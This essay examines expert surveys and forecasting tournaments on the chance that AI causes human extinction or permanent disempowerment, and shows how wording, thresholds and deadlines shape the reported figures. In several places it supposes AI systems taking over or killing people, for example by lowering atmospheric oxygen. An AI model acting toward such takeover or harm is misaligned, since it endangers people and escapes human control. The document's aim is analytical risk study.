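Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody could have noticed the inconsistency. The difference in means is unlikely to have arisen just because more pessimistic people happened to receive the version about loss of control. Given how widely the answers varied, random assignment would usually produce a gap of no more than about 2.3 percentage points between groups of this size, and the actual gap was 3.2 points. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the general version had a mean of 15.7% and the loss-of-control version 20.5%, with medians of 5% and 10%. Those groups had only about 150 people each, so the 2022 result is weak evidence by itself, but a second gap in the same direction makes chance less plausible.

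Rounding explains why the gap looks so large in the medians. People tend to answer with numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, so a median can stay at 5% while many answers change, then jump to 10% when a few more do. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because a median of 10% requires at least half of the answers to be 10% or more. That is about 340 of 661 people, and if ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

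The median therefore doubled although the mean rose by only about a fifth. Rounding can't explain why the mean rose at all, however.

The wording itself suggests two possible explanations. One is that "human inability to control" AI describes how the disaster would happen, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine it for themselves. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a specific story more probable than a broader event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. A researcher might have answered 2% to the general question after thinking briefly about chatbots, but 10% to the specific one after picturing machines that nobody could switch off.

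The other possibility is that some people read the question as conditional on humans being unable to control advanced AI. Suppose a researcher thinks this has a 20% chance of happening, and that extinction or disempowerment would then have a 50% chance. The researcher should answer 10% (20% × 50%), but would answer 50% if they took the loss of control for granted. If only 8% of respondents made this mistake and each answered 40 points too high, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole gap.

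AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud while they answered. This should have exposed a widespread misreading but could easily have missed one that affected 8% of people. The published results can't show whether people misread the question or didn't think of loss of control. Showing both versions to the same people would help, because those who hadn't thought of loss of control could then raise their answer to the general question.

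### Why a deadline made little difference

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. A time limit should lower the estimate, but the 1.8-point drop is small enough for chance to explain. If we take the two means at face value, about 89% of the risk falls within those 100 years.

That would make sense if researchers expect the most dangerous developments well before the deadline. But another part of the survey shows that their expectations about timing also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked some people when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116,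 even though the two sound almost equivalent.

Someone who has the 2047 date in mind has 76 years left before the 100-year deadline in 2123, so the deadline should exclude little of the risk. Someone who has 2116 in mind has only seven years left and should lower their answer a lot. The gap between the two dates persisted in the fourth survey, where they were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest that some people may think of physical work only when the question mentions occupations.

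### How far the 5% holds up

AI Impacts considers the finding of a median of at least 5% robust because four differently worded questions produced it: the three above and one about the overall impact of AI. The claim is fair for those four questions, but they have much in common. All of them mention human extinction and ask for a percentage without offering other risks for comparison.

Giving people comparisons can change their answers far more than any wording AI Impacts tried. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates were asked to estimate the existential risk from AI in different ways. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. People without such examples may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

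AI researchers have more quantitative training than most people, which might make them less susceptible to this effect. Grace and colleagues also report that respondents who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher figures. They therefore doubt that more examples of rare events would cut the researchers' answers drastically. The argument is indirect, since thinking about AI isn't the same as practising with small probabilities. Giving example odds to a random half of the researchers would be a better test.

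Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction questions. Random assignment can partly address this objection by showing how answers change with the cause or deadline in the question. Measuring the effect of mentioning extinction would also require a version that leaves it out.

Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and still worry more in daily life about misinformation or job losses. So a high probability given in answer to a direct question doesn't show that the respondent thinks about the subject much.

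### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a question about good outcomes. AI Impacts asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The 2,704 answers produced these results:

| Impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good", such as a rapid increase in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
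| "On balance good" | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| "On balance bad" | 18% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad", with human extinction as the example | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, so the medians can't be read as one typical person's forecast. On average, respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones. They gave an average of 91% to avoiding an extremely bad outcome, and less than a third of that was for extremely good outcomes.

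Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a similar set of five outcomes in a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They described the worst outcome as an "existential catastrophe", which Bostrom defines to include many futures in which people survive. AI Impacts instead gives extinction as its example of the worst outcome. Someone who expects people to live comfortably but AI systems to confine them to the Solar System might choose the worst category in Müller and Bostrom's survey and a milder one in AI Impacts' survey.

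Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These worried optimists were about 33% of all respondents (68.3% × 48.4%), and more than half of the 57.8% who put the risk that high. A list of p(doom) figures would not distinguish them from pessimists who gave the same number.

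A second oddity is that the mean for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question was only 9%. That category should include extinction, any similarly severe disempowerment, and other terrible futures, so its mean should be at least as high as the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. This is more surprising because the five-outcome question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, and extinction from AI is presumably more likely if such systems are certain to arrive than if they may never arrive.

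This time, nearly everyone who answered the general extinction question had also answered the five-outcome question. The most likely explanation is the question format. A question about a single event effectively offers two options, "it happens" and "it doesn't", while the other question offers five, and people tend to give some probability to every option they see. Respondents may also have classed some forms of disempowerment as merely "on balance bad", despite the word "severe" in the extinction question.

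Grace and colleagues note that the medians for the two questions are close, and suggest that most of the probability in the "extremely bad" category may come from extinction or permanent disempowerment. The means make this hard to accept as a precise account. The mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is almost twice the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, which couldn't happen if respondents had consistently treated the first as part of the second.

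The question format even affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023. On the five-outcome question, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On the general extinction question, the mean was roughly stable, going from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### How disempowerment dropped out

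AI Impacts' summary on social media, which DailyAI reproduced in January 2024, gave a median of 5% or more for AI "leading to human extinction or similar". This is brief but accurate, since "or similar" shows that the figure covers more than extinction. AI Impacts omits those words elsewhere. Grace and colleagues put the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and describe the figures in their table as probabilities that AI causes human extinction. AI Impacts' website introduces the same questions in much the same way.

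These headings leave out disempowerment, but anyone who reads the full wording beside the numbers can correct the mistake. Grey and Segerie's "14.4% extinction risk" also leaves out disempowerment.

The omission can hide large differences in how likely respondents think extinction is. Suppose a researcher shares Greenblatt's view that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, puts the probability of takeover at 16%, and thinks every takeover would end in either extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment. If AI can't cause either outcome without taking over, this researcher should answer 16% to AI Impacts' general question, but their probability of extinction is only 4%. Another researcher who expected almost every takeover to kill everyone could also answer 16%, and their probability of extinction would be almost that high. AI Impacts' data don't show which researcher is more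 typical. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would show this, and forecasting tournaments have gone further by using separate thresholds for mass death and extinction.

News reports introduced other errors. IFLScience gave 5% as the mean prediction, but it was the median. The mean for the general question was more than three times as high because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

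IFLScience also quoted a sentence from Grace and colleagues' paper that said between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The paper's abstract and the caption of the relevant chart use "at least 10%" and "10% or higher". The quoted sentence must be wrong, because if 51.4% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median for that version of the question would have been above 10%. The difference matters because many respondents answered exactly 10%.

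Coverage of the fourth survey has been more careful. Portfolio warns readers that the figures don't refer to extinction alone, and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also mentions permanent and serious harm to humanity's position when it gives the mean and the median.

### Asking AI safety leaders instead

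In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey that included a similar question. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The table shows these figures next to the closest results from AI Impacts.

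| Respondents | Date | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers in the fourth survey | December 2024 | AI advances | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | None given in the published summary | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

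The safety leaders' mean is about 20 points higher than that of the researchers who had a 100-year deadline. The two results differ in who answered, how the question was worded and when it was asked. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of its question, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of wording: the largest difference between the means was 5 points. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, the mean for the general version rose by about 2 points. Subtracting both leaves a gap of about 13 points, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered.

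That subtraction is only a rough guide, because the safety leaders' question differed in ways that AI Impacts never tested. If respondents included causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, their answers should be higher. They may also have counted milder forms of permanent disempowerment, since the summary doesn't require it to be as severe as extinction. The 2100 deadline should lower their answers, because it falls 23 years before the end of the researchers' 100 years. Much also happened in AI between the end of 2024 and February 2026, and researchers might give higher answers now.

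Safety leaders would be more worried for two reasons. People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe are more likely to make preventing it their career, so a survey of people in that career will produce high figures even if they learned nothing about the risk from their work. They have also spent much longer on the question than most AI researchers, and may know things the others don't. The link in the 2023 survey between thinking about AI risk and worrying about it fits both explanations, because the thinking could be either a cause or a result of the worry.

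Experience in AI research doesn't have the same effect. According to AI Impacts, 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects its fourth survey to underrepresent researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. The response rate in that survey was only 10%.

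A comparison is cleaner when the question stays the same and only the respondents change. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, twice that of the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023, and the models' answers varied much less. Their agreement is poor evidence about the risk because their answers aren't independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included reports of these surveys and lists of well-known people's p(doom) figures.

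The equivalent test for the safety leaders would give each of them one of AI Impacts' three versions at random. That would remove differences in wording from the comparison with researchers. It would reveal little about how wording affects the leaders themselves, because with 59 people, only about 20 would see each version. If their answers varied as much as the researchers' did, chance alone could produce gaps of around 15 points between versions, three times the largest wording effect AI Impacts found.

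## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: mass death and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Unlike AI Impacts, it asked about mass death and extinction separately, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100 for each.

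### Who took part and what they were paid for

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records from earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and they are the "domain experts" in the AI results.

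Participants worked through four stages, first forecasting alone and writing down their reasons, and later joining teams to discuss and revise their forecasts. Each team wrote a wiki with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the main points of disagreement. The institute paid prizes for good written arguments because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

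Paying for accuracy was harder, since nobody will know the answers for 2100 for decades and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. This gives people a reason to take a distant question seriously, but it rewards knowledge of the other participants rather than of the future. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

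The experts weren't a representative sample either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong.

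### The two thresholds

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans are left. The table gives median forecasts and includes the superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons as a comparison.

| Outcome | Cause and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die within five years | AI, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
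| More than 10% die within five years | AI, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% die within five years | Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

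For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Most of their disagreement about extinction therefore seems to be about whether AI will kill a large share of humanity. The extinction forecasts alone would not show this, because the experts might have thought a catastrophe was no more likely than the superforecasters did, but much deadlier. For 2050, the ratios are about 7 and 37, so the two groups also seem to differ a lot on how likely an early catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone.

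Whether nuclear weapons or AI looks like the bigger threat also depends on the severity and the date. The superforecasters consider nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction by then. They consider extinction from nuclear weapons ten times as likely as extinction from AI by 2030, but only a third as likely by 2050.

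Answers to the spending questions were split in a similar way. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. The institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, and in the survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters may think AI deserves less money in total than nuclear risk but is currently more underfunded.

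The teams' written arguments help explain why forecasters gave extinction a so much lower probability than catastrophe. Killing all but 5,000 people would mean reaching places where an AI system has little reason to go. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand, twice the threshold. Another thought an AI system at war with humanity would ignore remote villages for the same reason it would ignore raccoons. These arguments are strong if an AI system kills people only because they threaten it, but weaker if it changes the whole planet for its own purposes. Another team imagined, for example, an AI system lowering the level of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

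The median forecasts for extinction from AI were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled them as 6% and 1%, which match the medians for extinction from any cause. For catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

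### Why dividing the medians doesn't work

Dividing 0.38% by 2.13% gives 18%, and dividing 3% by 12% gives 25%. These ratios can be badly wrong as estimates of the chance each group would give that an AI catastrophe turns into extinction, because the person with the median answer on catastrophe may not be the person with the median answer on extinction. For one person's forecasts, the calculation would be nearly right, missing only extinctions so gradual that less than a tenth of humanity dies in any five-year period.

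Three invented forecasters show how.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Chance of extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ivan | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Julia | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 50% |

The ratio of the medians is 0.5% / 2%, or 25%. None of the three participants believes the conditional probability is 25%, and the median of their conditional probabilities is 50%. The right method is to calculate the ratio for each participant first and then take the median, which anyone can do because the institute has published the individual answers.

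Individual answers also vary far more than the medians suggest. According to an institute researcher's reply to a reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9% at the start of the tournament. The median in the table is one in a million, and at least one person answered zero.

The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, gave a median probability of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters. For extinction, their median was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. Anyone who trusts reciprocal scoring therefore has reason to lower the extinction estimate by a much larger proportion than the catastrophe estimate. There is some evidence that people with better reciprocal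 scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but none yet for forecasts this long.

### If AGI arrives by 2070

Different views about when advanced AI will arrive seem to explain only part of the gap between the groups. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. In the tournament itself, the same people had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

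Hadshar presents these answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the question she quotes is about "the probability of human extinction" and doesn't name a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, with no assumption about AGI. If many of them read the later question literally, part of the apparent jump from 0.225% to 1% comes from also counting nuclear war and pandemics. The later question also dropped the threshold of 5,000 survivors, which should lower the answers slightly.

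The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Someone who shares their view of the danger but considers AGI by 2070 nearly certain should start from about 1% rather than 0.38%.

### What the thresholds miss

Neither question covers an AI takeover in which few people die. If AI systems took control in 2060 and everyone lived comfortably but had no say in the future, the answer to both would still be "no". One team argued that AI systems that got involved in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy", because people could be useful to them. That argument supports lower forecasts in the tournament, but the outcome it describes would still count as doom for anyone who includes permanent disempowerment.

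A reader of the institute's summary asked how the superforecasters' 2.13% fitted with a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Samotsvety had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided no catastrophe came before AI systems that could plan and act strategically. Both figures could be right only if at most about 9% of takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects about half of humanity to die in an average takeover, would find that far too low. The two groups were answering different questions, but they probably also disagree about the danger, and the institute reached much the same view in its reply to the reader.

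The 10% threshold also groups very different disasters together. A pandemic that kills 900 million people and a war that leaves only a million alive both count as catastrophes. Paul Christiano's "most humans" falls between the tournament's two thresholds, so his 20% for mass death can't be matched to either. The five-year window excludes slower disasters, such as a famine that kills 15% of humanity over two decades. Because the extinction threshold is 5,000 survivors, some futures count as extinction even though people are still alive. Max Harms's acquaintances give a p(doom) near zero because they expect AI to keep a few thousand people alive, but under the tournament's definition they would have had to count many of those futures as extinction.

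The tournament's figure for p(doom) depends on how the term is defined. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. The tournament's extinction question is close to that definition and would put p(doom) at 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. But Growiec and Prettner also use "AI doom" for "human extinction or other catastrophic outcomes", and under that definition the figures would be at least 2.13% and 12%.

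### Percentages and odds

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. The institute also ran the experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, surveying 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

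In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to lightning killing someone in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The change of method cut the answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

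The ratio between the two estimates changed much less. The estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the estimate for extinction from AI with percentages, and twice as large with odds. So people may have had a rough sense of how the two risks compared, but almost no sense of how large either was.

The institute changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the 1-in-X format and how much from the examples. Readers of the announcement disagreed. One thought that odds by themselves make people think of lotteries, while percentages make them think of elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed two ways to repeat the survey, either of which would separate the effects. One would write the same rare events as percentages, and the other would give 1-in-X odds for common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

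It is also unknown how far the result applies to the tournament. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect there because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030 supports this, since it shows that they will go far below 1% without any examples. The critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds cut the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 would be 0.0003% and 0.00038%, and the disagreement between the groups would almost disappear. This case is hypothetical, but nobody has run the experiment that would rule it out.

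### The short-term forecasts, checked in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

| What happened in AI | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
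|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did much better than the college graduates, but they didn't beat simple rules that extended existing trends or assumed no change.

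The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their forecasts of disaster by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate to the 3% one.

It does weaken the superforecasters' case on timing. Anyone who gave a low risk because they expected AI to improve slowly should raise their estimate, especially for 2030 and 2050. How much is unclear, because the questions were about benchmarks, not harm. A gold medal in mathematics is also no evidence of whether an AI disaster would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

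### Other forecasts at more than one severity

A few other forecasts distinguish between levels of harm. Hadshar collected figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, and from an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. All the figures in this table are for 2100.

| Forecasters | Lower threshold for harm from AI | Probability | Higher threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
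| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% |
| Metaculus, as Hadshar reported it | Population falls by more than 10% | 3.99% | Population falls by more than 95% | 1.9% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Superintelligent AI kills a billion people | 5% | Superintelligent AI causes extinction | 5% |

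Differing definitions could entirely explain why the Metaculus forecasters' second figure is nearly half their first, a larger share than the superforecasters'. The Metaculus forecasters may not expect an AI disaster to be deadlier. A 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive, 80,000 times as many as the tournament allows, so many disasters would meet the Metaculus threshold but not the tournament's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey the two medians are equal, as one would expect if respondents shared John Clark Levin's view that superintelligence will kill almost everyone or almost no one, though medians can also coincide through rounding to 5%.

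*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) is more recent and uses a far lower threshold and a much earlier deadline. It reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers between them. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for the period 2025–2030. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The experts put all 24 above 5%.

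These percentages are much higher than the tournament's 0.35%, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament also set a much higher threshold. Its 10% of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's example of a million deaths. A disaster can also qualify in the Delphi study through financial losses alone, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. An expert could expect several disasters of Katrina's size by 2030 and still agree with the superforecasters about mass death. The Delphi experts also answered three years later, after much of the progress that the tournament's participants had underestimated.

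The 24 figures also can't be added together to get the overall chance of a catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 5% chance of causing one and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 5%. The risks do overlap, since a cyberattack by a dangerously capable AI system could count under at least two of the headings, but the separate probabilities don't show by how much.

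## Sceptics and worried forecasters asked about the next thousand years

After four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, the views of superforecasters and AI experts had hardly converged. Some readers blamed the format, since AI was only one of many topics and few of the experts seemed able to make a strong case for worrying about it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. It released the results in March 2024. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

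### Two groups that disagreed from the start

In the tournament, the 11 sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the worried group, the institute wanted 11 people who would probably give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, readers can't use the size of the gap to estimate how far superforecasters and safety researchers disagree in general.

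The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median member of the worried group spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with someone from the other group in which each summarised the other's view. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between them.

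Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under a much narrower definition than Bostrom's or Ord's. It covered only human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that, for at least a million continuous years starting before 2100, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stayed below one million. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022.

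An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count, even if it were permanent. One member of the worried group cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive. They had become less worried about extinction, but not necessarily about losing control.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
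|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. The median of 11 answers is the sixth in order of size, and the same person in the worried group gave it both times. This forecaster went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than the forecaster had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Five others in the group also lowered their forecasts, two of them because of policy responses, and nobody raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

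### What the 30% and 40% refer to

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also ran a survey with more outcomes and longer periods. Six of the outcomes were bad. In three of them, humans go extinct, either because people use AI to cause extinction, because AI systems intend it, or by accident. In the fourth, AI cuts the human population to less than half its 2023 level. In the last two, at least half the 2023 population survives, but quality of life is very low because of either human misuse of AI or the AI systems themselves. Quality of life counted as very low if the median country scored below 4 out of 10 when its people rated their own lives. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

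The next table gives each group's median probability that at least one of the six happens in a given period.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of the six by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% to get the figures people usually quote, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Adding the other three rows instead gives 39% and 39.6%. Neither method is wrong, because the rows are medians and need not sum to 100%, but the gap between the groups is 10 points with the first method and 0.6 points with the second.

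80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* mainly argues that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. That is fair as long as "catastrophe" includes widespread misery. It doesn't follow that both sides expect much the same disaster, with the sceptics merely expecting it to be slower and milder.

### Do they differ mainly about speed and severity?

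The survey changed both the outcome and the deadline, so it helps to separate the two. Each cell gives the worried group's median first.

| | By 2100 | By 3023 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% and 0.12% | No forecast |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 35% and 7.6% | 40% and 30% |

Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the two groups' forecasts from about 170 to less than 5, and extending the deadline then cuts it to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from the broader outcome. In percentage points, however, the broader outcome widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the later deadline then narrows it to 10. Nobody forecast the most important combination, existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years, so the survey can't show whether the sceptics think AI will eventually destroy humanity.

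The forecasts for individual outcomes suggest that the groups had different disasters in mind. The first and last rows below are sums of medians, so they are approximate.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, by any of the three routes | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| At least half survive, but with very low wellbeing | 3% | 6.5% |

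Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the worried group's total, while very low wellbeing makes up more than four-fifths of the sceptics'. The sceptics also considered low wellbeing more likely than the worried group did. For the periods after 2100, participants gave only a combined forecast for the six outcomes, so the sceptics' 30% could consist almost entirely of futures in which people live badly, for example under an AI-powered surveillance state. Someone who defines doom as extinction would not count those futures.

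There is good evidence that the two groups disagree about how quickly AI will transform the world. Both thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI would be slow to master physical work, and that powerful AI might exist without being widely used.

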